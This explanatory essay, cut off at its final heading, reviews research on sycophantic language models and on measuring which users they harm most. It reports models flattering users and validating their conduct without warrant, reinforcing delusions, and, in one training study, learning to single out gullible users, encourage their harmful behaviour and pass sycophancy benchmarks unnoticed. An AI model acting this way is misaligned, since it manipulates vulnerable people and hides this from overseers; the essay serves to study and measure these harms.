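# Measuring which users sycophantic language models harm most

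## Sycophancy and what an average effect conceals

Sycophancy is the tendency of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to agree with, flatter or validate a user when this is unwarranted. It became a public issue in 2025, when OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o after users noticed, as LaMontagne recounts in *AI Sycophancy*, that the model had become almost impossible to disagree with. Some experiments have since found that talking with a sycophantic model changes people's judgement on average. An average doesn't show whether the model affects everyone slightly or a few people heavily, and the right protection depends on which is true.

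### Factual and social sycophancy

In the simplest case, a user makes a false claim that anyone can check, such as that Nice is the capital of France, and the model agrees. Early tests of sycophancy mostly took this form. The tester included a belief in the question and counted how often the model went along with it.

Social sycophancy is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, views or self-image, and it can occur without any false factual claim. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other members vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The writer had found no bins in a park and had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o cleared the writer of blame and called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human reply blamed the writer, explaining that parks don't provide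 bins because visitors should take their rubbish home and because bins attract vermin. The two replies disagree about who was at fault, which can't be settled by consulting a reference source.

A model can flatter a user by disagreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you". The answer contradicts the user's statement but still validates the user, so a test that counts agreement with explicit claims would miss it.

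Judging whether affirmation is "unwarranted" requires a standard, and where no fact is at issue researchers have to choose one. The 2025 study used human advice. Across eight models, replies to open-ended personal questions offered emotional validation 76% of the time, compared with 22% for human replies, and accepted the user's framing of the problem 90% of the time, compared with 60%. On posts where the forum had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer in 42% of cases. The study uses the human answers to the open-ended questions only to show how much affirmation is normal between people, not as correct answers.

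Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, did not use that yardstick. They had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The ratings fell into three clusters, which they named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Sycophancy scores also correlated positively with perceived empathy, so a reader who sees only the reply may struggle to tell the warmth that users want from the flattery that worries researchers.

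All these figures describe how models behave. A model might flatter users in nine replies out of ten without changing their opinions, so measuring the effect on users requires experiments on people.

### How an experiment measures the effect on people

Suppose Maria has quarrelled with her sister and talks it over with a chatbot. Afterwards she rates how far she was in the right, from 1 (entirely wrong) to 7 (entirely right), and this rating is the outcome. Her two potential outcomes are Y(1), the rating she would give after talking with a sycophantic model, and Y(0), the rating she would give after talking with a different model used for comparison. If Y(1) is 5 and Y(0) is 3, the effect of the sycophantic model on Maria is 2 points.

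Nobody can observe those 2 points. Maria has one conversation and gives one rating, so the rating she would have given after talking to the other model remains unknown. Asking her before and after the conversation does not solve the problem, because twenty minutes spent thinking about her sister might change her rating whatever the chatbot writes. She cannot try both models in turn either, because she would remember the first conversation during the second.

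Experimenters get around this problem by comparing groups of people instead of studying Maria alone. They recruit, say, 1,000 people who have a quarrel to discuss and toss a coin to decide which model each person talks with, a method called random assignment. Because the toss doesn't depend on anyone's temper, age, loneliness or the gravity of the quarrel, the two groups in a large sample will be similar in all these respects, apart from chance differences. Their potential outcomes will also be similar, so the ratings of people who talked with the comparison model can stand in for the ratings the others would have given if they had talked with it. Without random assignment, the comparison could easily mislead, because people who seek out a flattering chatbot may already have been surer of themselves, or lonelier.

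What the experimenters estimate is the average effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean over everyone in the population. In words: take the rating each person would give after talking with the sycophantic model, subtract the rating the same person would give after talking with the comparison model, and average these differences over everybody. The individual differences are all invisible, but the mean of a set of differences equals the difference between the two means:

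E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Each term on the right is something that one of the two groups supplies. The experimenter subtracts one group's mean rating from the other's and has an estimate, with a margin of error that shrinks as the sample grows. (The method also assumes that one participant's conversation leaves the other participants' ratings alone, which might fail if Maria's sister had signed up too.)

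Experiments report averages because of this shortcut, but it does not work for everything a parent or regulator might want to know. For instance, the share of people whose rating the sycophantic model raised depends on how each person's two potential outcomes compare, and the experiment records only one of them per person.

An average effect also depends on the outcome measured and the two models compared. In the 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the comparison model disapproved of what the user had done. The experiments included no neutral version, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies for approval. Their average effects therefore measure the difference between affirmation and criticism, and don't show how much of that difference comes from the affirmation.

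*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a different set-up. An ordinary model that was measurably sycophantic still tended to improve people's judgement across a broad set of decision tasks that the researchers had fixed in advance. Making the model more sycophantic weakened the improvement, so a sycophantic adviser can be better than none but still help less than a franker one. The researchers acknowledge that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's leanings in matters closer to their identity, and cite existing work on politics and on conflict between groups.

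### Two populations with the same average

Suppose we could see both potential outcomes for every person in two populations of 1,000. Everyone has behaved badly in a quarrel and would give a rating of 2 after talking with the comparison model. The rating is the mean of two questions, so it can include half points.

| Population | People | Y(0) | Y(1) | Effect on each person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
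| Even | 1,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Concentrated | 900 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 100 | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The average effect is 0.5 in the even population and (900 × 0 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 0.5 in the concentrated population. In both populations, the mean rating is 2 with the comparison model and 2.5 with the sycophantic model, so a report that gave only the means would be the same for each.

The damage could differ greatly between the two populations, and the average does not show which is worse off. Suppose people stop being willing to apologise once their rating passes 4. Then the sycophantic model prevents no apologies in the even population and 100 in the concentrated one. If people instead stop being willing at a rating of 2.25, it prevents 1,000 apologies in the even population and still only 100 in the concentrated one.

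The average effect is also a poor guide to protecting users. Suppose a measure cancels the effect completely but can reach only 100 people. In the even population, it removes a tenth of the total shift, whichever 100 people it reaches. In the concentrated population, it removes the whole shift if it reaches the right 100, but only about a tenth if the 100 are chosen at random. Finding the vulnerable people therefore helps only in the concentrated population. Making the model less sycophantic for everyone would work in both populations, but in the concentrated one, 900 people would get no benefit to offset anything they disliked about the change.

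In this example, a researcher who looked at the full spread of ratings in the concentrated population, and not just at the mean, would notice a cluster of sevens among the users of the sycophantic model and suspect that the effect was concentrated. But in a real experiment, participants start at every point of the scale, so a seven may come from someone whom the model moved by five points or from someone who was certain all along.

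### Three views of who is at risk

Researchers disagree about which users sycophancy harms. Some conclude from average effects that almost anyone is susceptible. Clinicians and developers often say the danger falls on a small vulnerable group. Others think sycophancy helps some users and harms others.

Cheng and colleagues recruited ordinary adults rather than patients, and found that a single interaction shifted participants' judgements on average. They infer that "almost anyone can be susceptible". The average alone doesn't support this, because it could be the same whether a few people shifted a lot or everyone shifted a little. But they also tested whether demographics, personality and attitudes to AI altered the effect, and it largely persisted, with a few traits and perceptions making it stronger. How strongly these tests support the inference depends on how large a difference between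 people they could have detected.

Clinicians start with people who have become ill. In *Delusions by design?*, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) reviewed about 15 cases and concluded that chatbots reinforce delusional beliefs in people vulnerable to psychosis. They found no sign so far that chatbots cause schizophrenia in people without an existing vulnerability, and they write that nobody knows how common the reinforcement is. In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) describe AI psychosis as a familiar illness in a contemporary form. Patients have long included radio and television in their delusions, and the new hazard is that chatbots reply and tend to agree.

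Developers have described the group at risk as small. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls conversations that raise such concerns "extremely rare" and estimates that 0.07% of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". A New York Times report, excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, cites mental health professionals who say this may understate the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

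One percentage counts people who show signs in a single week, and the other counts people with a disposition. Neither measures the chatbot's effect, since some of these users would have been ill without it. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) note in *Characterizing the spiral* that, with more than 800 million weekly users, even 0.07% comes to half a million people. They also distinguish cases in which a chatbot worsens an existing illness from cases in which symptoms appear in someone previously healthy. If cases in previously healthy people turned out to be common, the vulnerable group would be hard to identify in advance.

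The claim that people are generally susceptible to sycophancy is compatible, up to a point, with the claim that only a small group is in danger, because the evidence for each concerns a different outcome. Sycophancy could make nearly everyone slightly more stubborn in quarrels while contributing to delusions in only a few people.

Researchers who expect sycophancy to bring benefits as well as harms point to what users want from a chatbot. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed six months of discussion on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and concluded that sycophancy "does not have a uniformly negative effect". People living with trauma, mental health struggles or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. Forum posts show what people value, which may not be what is good for them, and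 users in some of the same discussions said isolated and unwell people were the most likely to become dependent on the validation. Morrin and colleagues likewise think chatbots may help people vulnerable to psychosis cope, but may also destabilise them. LaMontagne describes a project under way at MIT that is testing whether sycophancy helps less confident users and harms those who already rely on AI too much.

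An average could also hide people who benefit from the sycophantic model. If 600 people in the quarrel example moved up by 1.5 points and 400 moved down by 1, perhaps because reassurance made it easier for them to admit fault, the average effect would again be 0.5. Replacing the sycophantic model with the comparison model would leave those 400 people worse off.

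## What makes a user vulnerable: exposure, susceptibility and stakes

In the concentrated population described above, the 100 people whom the sycophantic model moved differed from the other 900 only in reacting to it more strongly. Real users also differ in how much a model flatters them and how much they lose if they act on the flattery. "Vulnerable" can refer to any of these differences, and an intervention that addresses one may not affect the others.

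### A rough accounting of harm

Exposure is how often and how strongly a model is sycophantic towards a given user. Susceptibility is how far a given amount of sycophancy changes the user's beliefs or behaviour. Stakes are the damage that follows from such a change. For a single conversation, the three combine roughly like this:

expected harm = chance of unwarranted affirmation × change in the chance of a bad act × cost of the act

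The middle term, susceptibility, is the chance that the user does something harmful after an affirming reply, minus the chance that the same user does it after a franker one. As with the effect on Maria, researchers can estimate this difference only for groups.

Suppose Tom asks a chatbot whether he was right to skip a friend's birthday party, and Ana asks whether she should resign after a row with her manager. Tom might then refuse to apologise, which does 1 unit of harm on a common scale. Ana might give up a job she needs, which does 10 units. The model wrongly affirms Tom in 50% of such conversations and Ana in 30%. Affirmation raises each person's chance of the harmful act by two percentage points.

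Tom: 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01

Ana: 0.3 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.06

The model flatters Ana less often than Tom, and the two are equally suggestible, but her expected harm is six times his. Researchers would conclude that Tom was worse off if they only counted sycophantic replies, and would find no difference if they only measured how easily flattery sways each user.

The formula is crude. It counts how often a model affirms the user but not how strongly, so the susceptibility term has to include any extra effect of stronger affirmation. It also covers only one conversation. Someone who consults a chatbot every day runs the risk every day, and the tenth affirmation may have a larger effect than the first or no further effect. Susceptibility can be negative if reassurance makes a user more willing to apologise. The formula omits baseline risk, the chance of the bad act without the sycophantic model, which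 may still matter when choosing whom to protect.

Using averages in the formula causes a more serious problem. Suppose Ana has ten conversations with the chatbot, nine in ordinary weeks and one in the week her marriage ends.

| Conversation | Chance of affirmation | Change in chance of bad act | Cost | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each of nine ordinary ones | 0.3 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.003 |
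| The one in the crisis | 0.6 | 0.11 | 11 | 0.726 |
| Average of all ten | 0.33 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.0753 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.33 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0132. The true average harm is 0.0753, almost six times as much, and 96% of it comes from a single conversation. The shortcut fails because all three quantities are high at the same moment. For two quantities X and Y, the exact relation is:

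E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when X and Y tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The same arithmetic applies if the ten conversations belong to ten different people. An analyst who combines average exposure from one study, average susceptibility from another and typical stakes from a third will understate the harm if the same people are high on all three. The analyst will overstate it if the users whom models flatter most are also the hardest to influence.

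### Traits, states and situations

Vulnerability also varies in how long it lasts. Traits, such as a disposition to psychosis or a habit of deferring to others, last for years, while states, such as grief, a manic episode or distress after a break-up, pass. Situational vulnerability depends on the user's circumstances and what they are asking about. A novice can't tell a good answer from a bad one, and a person with no one else to ask gets no second opinion. A barrister who can tell when a chatbot is wrong about contract law is a novice when she asks about her own chemotherapy.

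Any of these can affect more than one part of the formula. Mania may raise both susceptibility and stakes by making a person more likely to believe that a business plan is brilliant and to put their savings into it. Isolation may raise exposure, because the person talks to the chatbot instead of friends, and susceptibility, because no friend contradicts what it says.

Researchers can record a trait once, before the experiment, but a state may change during the experiment, possibly because of the chatbot. If a sycophantic model worsens users' mania for a week and a researcher then records who is manic, that record partly reflects the model's effect. A state can therefore serve as an effect modifier (a characteristic with which the average effect varies) only if the researcher measures it before the first message.

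The number of vulnerable users also depends on how long vulnerability lasts. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but these may not be the same people each week. If the condition is temporary, many more users will have it at some point over several years than in any one week.

### Vulnerability in the EU AI Act

European law uses "vulnerability" more narrowly. Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The prohibition took effect in February 2025 and covers a system only if its aim or effect is to materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or someone else.

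In this text, distorted behaviour corresponds to susceptibility, and significant harm corresponds to stakes. Harm to others counts, so if a chatbot inflames a quarrel between a user and their sister, harm to the sister could in principle count too. Only the verb "exploit" brings in exposure, and its scope is debatable. A chatbot that flatters everybody alike does not obviously exploit anyone's age or disability, even if the young or the ill suffer most from it.

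The three legal grounds consist mainly of lasting traits and social circumstances. Grief and infatuation do not fit them easily, and mania fits only if it is part of an illness that counts as a disability. The grounds also do not cover a healthy, prosperous adult who asks about a subject he knows nothing about. Article 5(1)(a), which bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, protects everyone, but it applies only when such a technique is used. The list of grounds reflects whom lawmakers wanted to protect, so it is not evidence that sycophancy affects those people more than others.

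### Memory and personal profiles

Exposure is the easiest of the three components to study, because researchers can send a model messages from different users, real or invented, and compare the replies. Studying susceptibility requires experiments on people. In one such experiment, Cheng and colleagues found no trait that significantly changed how sycophancy affected users' opinion of the model.

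Two people might get different replies to the same question partly because many chatbots keep information about past conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 38 students at American colleges. For two weeks the students used a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, based on posts to a Reddit forum that had blamed the writers, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

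Each model answered under three conditions: with no background, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, which is a summary of the student that a model extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
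| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Gemini 2.5 Pro would therefore have given far more affirmation to someone who asked for advice with a memory profile switched on than to someone who asked the same thing without one. The 45-point figure is less reliable than it looks, though. The researchers' regression allows the change to differ by gender and politics, so the figure describes only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals. The estimates for the other participants did not differ significantly.

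It is also unclear how much of the increase came from personal information. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may itself have encouraged agreement. When the researchers filled the context with unrelated conversations that contained no information about the student, sycophancy still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, come closer to isolating the effect of personal information. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users, each containing a claim that a model might wrongly endorse, and tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else changed it very little. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude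 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, and was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. These figures describe how models respond to clear, neat profiles of invented users, and what a model remembers about a real user may be patchier.

People who reveal more about themselves may also get answers closer to their own opinions. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain political issues and had students rate how closely each explanation reflected their views. Conversation history alone made no significant difference. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale.

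### Demographic groups and mental illness

Jain and colleagues found no significant association between sycophancy and gender or political views. With only 19 men and 19 other participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and because all of them were students, it could not examine age or education across the wider population. As the researchers point out, the 2025 *Social Sycophancy* study had instead found that models affirmed male advice-seekers less than others.

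Experiments with invented users have found larger differences. *Intersectional Sycophancy* (Maltbie and Raval, 2026) examined how a user's perceived demographics affect a model's false validation. According to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026), Hispanic personas drew particularly high levels of sycophancy. A persona makes the user's identity prominent, whereas most histories and profiles in the student study included the person's gender among many other details. Both results could be right if models react to an identity that stands out and largely ignore one that doesn't. In that case, the persona result would overstate the sycophancy most Hispanic users encounter, since few people mention their ethnicity before asking a question.

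For mental illness, too, the evidence comes from simulation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) simulated users with psychological vulnerabilities, such as insecure attachment and obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), who approached chatbots with various aims. The chatbots behaved in significantly more concerning ways with these users than with simulated controls, but the results also depended on the user's aim. Conversations with simulated OCD patients generally went comparatively well, except when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or was planning something risky.

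The researchers conclude that the danger is specific to vulnerable users and not a general property of chatbots. This may be too strong, because simulated patients write different messages from simulated controls. Some of the gap may come from riskier requests, which a healthy person could also make. The score also covers concerning behaviour in general, not just sycophancy.

### Confident and distressed wording

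A model usually has no diagnosis of the user, only what the user writes. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested how wording affects sycophancy by presenting the same situations to nine models in eight versions. One version was neutral, and six added a line in which the user sounded sure, hesitant or upset, asked for reassurance, claimed that other people agreed, or raised the opposing view. The last told the model to judge independently. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often increased sycophancy relative to the neutral version, while the opposing view and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it.

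The size of the shift depended on the task. When asked for open-ended advice, many of the models affirmed the user under nearly every wording, so distress could not increase affirmation much. When they had to agree or disagree with a statement that rested on an unsupported assumption, several changed their answers a good deal. All nine models had downloadable weights and most were small, so the pattern may differ in the products that most people use.

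How confidently a user writes also seems to matter. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Dubois and colleagues in which models could become more sycophantic when users expressed certainty, made statements or wrote in the first person. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) introduces a measure of how the commitment in a user's wording changes a model's response. It cites experiments that found substantially more sycophancy when users did not phrase their message as a question. A person who writes "I was right to cut her off" may therefore get more agreement than one who asks "Was I right to cut her off?"

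Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that, with no profile present, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of messages that signalled a lot. Part of this gap may come from the grading, because the automated grader took the user's openness into account when judging whether agreement was appropriate. The messages also differed in other ways. If the gap is real, people who reject disagreement get the most affirmation, but the effect on harm is hard to predict because many of them may already be too certain for affirmation to move them further.

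Experiments that change only the wording of a request show that models reply differently when the user sounds sadder or more certain. But people who are sad or certain may also ask about different things, so these experiments don't show whether they get more sycophancy overall.

### Sadness and models trained to be warm

Developers often train chatbots to sound friendly, and that training may change how a model responds to unhappy users. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in about 1,600 conversations in a warmer tone, keeping the content the same, and further trained each of five models on these conversations. They then asked the warm and original versions questions with checkable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

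The warm versions' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the message contained a sentence such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", the gap grew to 11.9 points. Expressions of anger or happiness made no significant difference. The user expressed no opinion about the answer in these questions, so the figures measure accuracy, not sycophancy. To test sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to the question, and the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

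The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports results for each model, so readers can look at sadness and a wrong belief together. The figures below show how much higher the warm version's error rate was than the original's, in percentage points, when the user stated a wrong belief.

| Model | No added context | User expresses sadness |
| --- | --- | --- |
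| Llama-8B | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Simple average | 8.6 | 14.7 |

On average, warm models become more sycophantic towards sad users, but three of the five models account for nearly all of the effect. Sadness hardly affected the original versions, whose accuracy on these questions changed by about two points at most. The extra risk to unhappy users therefore came from the combination of sadness and warmth training, and only in some models. This combination could be harmful in practice if lonely or unhappy people tend to choose chatbots designed as companions.

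The researchers acknowledge that their tests may overestimate the risk, because people may rarely combine a personal disclosure with a factual question in one message. The tests could also underestimate it, because the models were trained on varied everyday conversations, and a companion product might use far more emotional material. The researchers found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

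Ibrahim and colleagues also tested messages in which the user said that a lot depended on the answer, such as a career or a signed contract. When the question contained a wrong belief, all five original models were 0.6 to 3.5 points less accurate with these messages than when the user mentioned no stakes, though differences this small may be partly chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a matched profile raised inappropriate agreement by almost the same amount at high stakes (6.99 points) as at medium stakes (6.94 points). Neither result suggests that models flatter less when the stakes are higher, so neither gives a reason to expect Ana's 30% to fall because she has more to lose.

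### The product through which a user reaches the model

Most of the studies above tested models through an application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect a model to their own software. The public mostly uses websites and apps, where companies add their own instructions and features. Klem and Peters sent four models the same accounts of personal conflicts through both channels. They scored four forms of social sycophancy, including softened criticism and siding with whichever party was asking.

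Across the four forms, ChatGPT gave sycophantic responses 81.6% of the time on its consumer website and 63.6% through the API. Rates were also higher on the website for Claude (63.8% and 45.4%) and Gemini (57.4% and 47.1%). DeepSeek's rate was lower on the website (60.5%) than through the API (68.3%). Through the API, DeepSeek took the user's side in both versions of the same conflict in 82.3% of cases, compared with 43.0% on the website.

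People who can use an API tend to get franker replies from three of these four models, so technical skill may protect some users without their noticing. The comparison also suggests that API studies often understate the sycophancy ordinary users encounter. Klem and Peters started a new conversation for every message, so memory does not explain the gap, but they could not tell which feature of the websites did. Companies change these products often, and the figures describe them only as they were when tested.

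### Models that learned to single out gullible users

In the studies so far, differences in exposure were mostly side effects of a profile, a phrase or a product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training can concentrate sycophancy on the people who respond to it. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or violence.

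The researchers described some of these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Gullible users gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged what they wanted to do, while independent users preferred sound advice. After each round of answers, the researchers trained the model towards those that earned approval and away from the rest. Neither encouraging everyone nor giving everyone sound advice would have pleased both groups, so a model scored highest by telling them apart from their descriptions and treating them differently. Training produced such a model even when only 2% of the users were gullible. It encouraged them in harmful behaviour and gave the other 98% appropriate answers. In a further test, the effect persisted when the descriptions no longer called any users gullible.

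Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% gullible users scored no differently from the original. A tester who read 100 conversations with randomly chosen users would expect to find only two with gullible users, and might dismiss them as flukes.

No real people took part in the experiment, and another language model supplied the ratings, so it shows what training on user feedback can produce, not what any company's training has produced. Some people may also give encouragement a thumbs-up without acting on it. But if the users who reward flattery are also the ones who act on it, this kind of training makes exposure and susceptibility rise together, and multiplying their averages would understate the harm. Article 5(1)(b) does not include gullibility among its grounds, so a company whose product behaved this way might escape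 the prohibition unless those users were also vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

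## Effect modification between kinds of user

To find out whether some kinds of user are more susceptible than others, researchers estimate the average effect separately for each kind. Suppose the experimenters in the quarrel example ask all participants, before they chat, whether they are lonely. The coin toss also assigns the models at random within each group, so the experimenters can compare mean ratings there just as they did for the whole sample. They are then estimating the conditional average effect:

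τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

The vertical bar means "among people for whom". X is a characteristic, or a list of them, and x is one of its values. If X is loneliness, τ(lonely) is the average effect among lonely people. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) uses τ for effects measured as ratios, but here τ always means a difference.

A characteristic is an effect modifier if τ(x) varies with x. *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (VanderWeele, 2009) adds that the characteristic must not be an effect of the exposure.

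τ(x) is still an average, so it can hide differences within a group. In the concentrated population described earlier, the sycophantic model moved 100 people by 5 points and the other 900 not at all. If those 100 are exactly the lonely people, τ(x) is 5 for the lonely and 0 for everyone else. If one in ten lonely people and one in ten of the others are among the 100, τ(x) is 0.5 in both groups, and loneliness does not modify the effect. A study that finds no effect modifiers has therefore not shown that sycophancy affects everyone alike.

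τ(x) can also differ between kinds of user who are equally susceptible. If the sycophantic model flatters lonely users more than others, τ(lonely) may be larger only because they were exposed to more flattery.

### Predictors and baseline risk

A trait can be closely related to the outcome without modifying the effect. In the invented results below, half the participants are stubborn and half are lonely.

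| Group | Mean rating, comparison model | Mean rating, sycophantic model | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stubborn | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Not stubborn | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Lonely | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Not lonely | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Stubborn people rate themselves 2 points higher whichever model they use, so stubbornness predicts the rating, but the sycophantic model changes their ratings no more than it changes other people's. Loneliness does not predict ratings after talking with the comparison model, yet the sycophantic model's effect on lonely people is three times as large as on other people.

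In the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that controlling for participants' traits barely changed the estimated effect of sycophancy. That would be true even if some traits modified the effect strongly. In the table, for example, the average effect is 1 point whether or not the analyst controls for loneliness. Only their separate tests of whether each trait changed the effect provide evidence about who is susceptible.

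A high baseline risk is also easy to mistake for a large effect. Suppose 40% of users in a manic episode make a ruinous purchase within a month, whichever model they talk to. Someone who counted ruinous purchases among chatbot users would find many in this group and might blame the chatbot, even though a less sycophantic model would prevent none of these purchases.

### Markers and causes

If an experiment finds a larger effect on lonely people, it does not show that loneliness makes people susceptible or that helping them find company would protect them. The experimenters randomised only the model, so lonely participants may differ from the rest in many other ways. For instance, they may be more depressed, and depression may be what makes flattery persuasive.

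VanderWeele illustrates the problem with a randomised trial of a drug that affects blood pressure. A gene alters the drug's effect and is also associated with hair colour. The effect will then probably differ between people with different hair colours, which makes hair colour an effect modifier, but dyeing a patient's hair would do nothing. He reserves the term "interaction" for cases where changing the second factor would change the effect of the first. If Y(1, q) is the rating someone would give after talking with the sycophantic model if we also set their loneliness to level q, interaction means that

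E[Y(1, lonely) − Y(0, lonely)] ≠ E[Y(1, not lonely) − Y(0, not lonely)]

Each side is an average over the whole population, the first with everybody made lonely and the second with nobody lonely. τ(x) instead compares people who are already lonely with people who are not. To estimate the interaction, researchers would have to either randomise loneliness too, perhaps by offering half the participants a befriending scheme, or measure and adjust for everything that influences both loneliness and the ratings.

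Interaction can also exist without effect modification. In another of VanderWeele's examples, a diet drug works better in children who exercise, but the children who exercise most also eat the most sugar, and the two influences cancel out. He considers exact cancellation unlikely, but partial cancellation could easily hide much of an interaction. Similarly, loneliness might make people more susceptible to sycophancy, but lonely people might also have learned to discount praise through long use of chatbots.

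Whether a trait must cause susceptibility or can simply be a marker of it depends on the intervention. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, discuss an imagined trial of housing for homeless adults in which the programme does more for people with part-time jobs. Administrators can use that result to identify whom the programme helps most. They can't infer that finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better for them, because employment may only be a sign of better mental health. Similarly, a developer deciding which users to protect can use loneliness as a marker, while a charity hoping to reduce susceptibility by relieving loneliness needs to know whether it is a cause. But a marker that works in one population may fail in another where loneliness is associated with different traits or circumstances.

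### How the scale changes the answer

The outcomes so far have been ratings, but many of the harms that worry people are events that either happen or don't. Suppose the outcome is that a user stops taking a prescribed medicine within a month. In group A, 2% of users stop after talking with the comparison model and 4% stop after talking with the sycophantic one. In group B, the figures are 20% and 30%.

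| Measure | Group A | Group B | Larger in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk difference | 2 points | 10 points | B |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 1.71 | A |

The risk ratio is one risk divided by the other. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a risk of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The odds ratio is one set of odds divided by the other.

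All three rows are correct. If two groups have different baseline risks and the model has some effect, the effect must differ between the groups on at least one of the first two scales. If the risk in group B had risen from 20% to 22%, the differences would have been equal, but the ratios would have been 2 and 1.1. If it had risen to 40%, the ratios would have been equal, but the differences would have been 2 and 20 points. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction "on some scale" is uninteresting in itself, since it means only that both factors have some effect on the outcome.

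The exception is an effect that changes direction between groups. If sycophancy makes some people more likely to stop their medicine and others less likely, perhaps because reassurance calms their fears about side effects, the difference will appear on every scale. VanderWeele and Knol describe a breast cancer trial of this kind. Among women under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, a larger share were free of disease after three years if their treatment did not include the drug tamoxifen. The reverse was true in all other groups.

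Researchers often use whichever scale their software reports. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, produces odds ratios automatically. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, in which 61% assessed whether an effect varied between groups but only one study reported a measure based on differences.

The odds ratio for a whole population can also fall outside the range of its subgroups' odds ratios, which can mislead anyone comparing a subgroup with the whole. Colnet and colleagues give an invented example in which a drug has an odds ratio of about 0.17 among women and about 0.17 among everyone else, but 0.26 in the two groups combined. Because an odds ratio of 1 means no effect, the drug appears to work better in each group than in the whole population. The overall risk difference, by contrast, is always the average of the groups'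 risk differences, weighted by group size.

### The case for absolute differences

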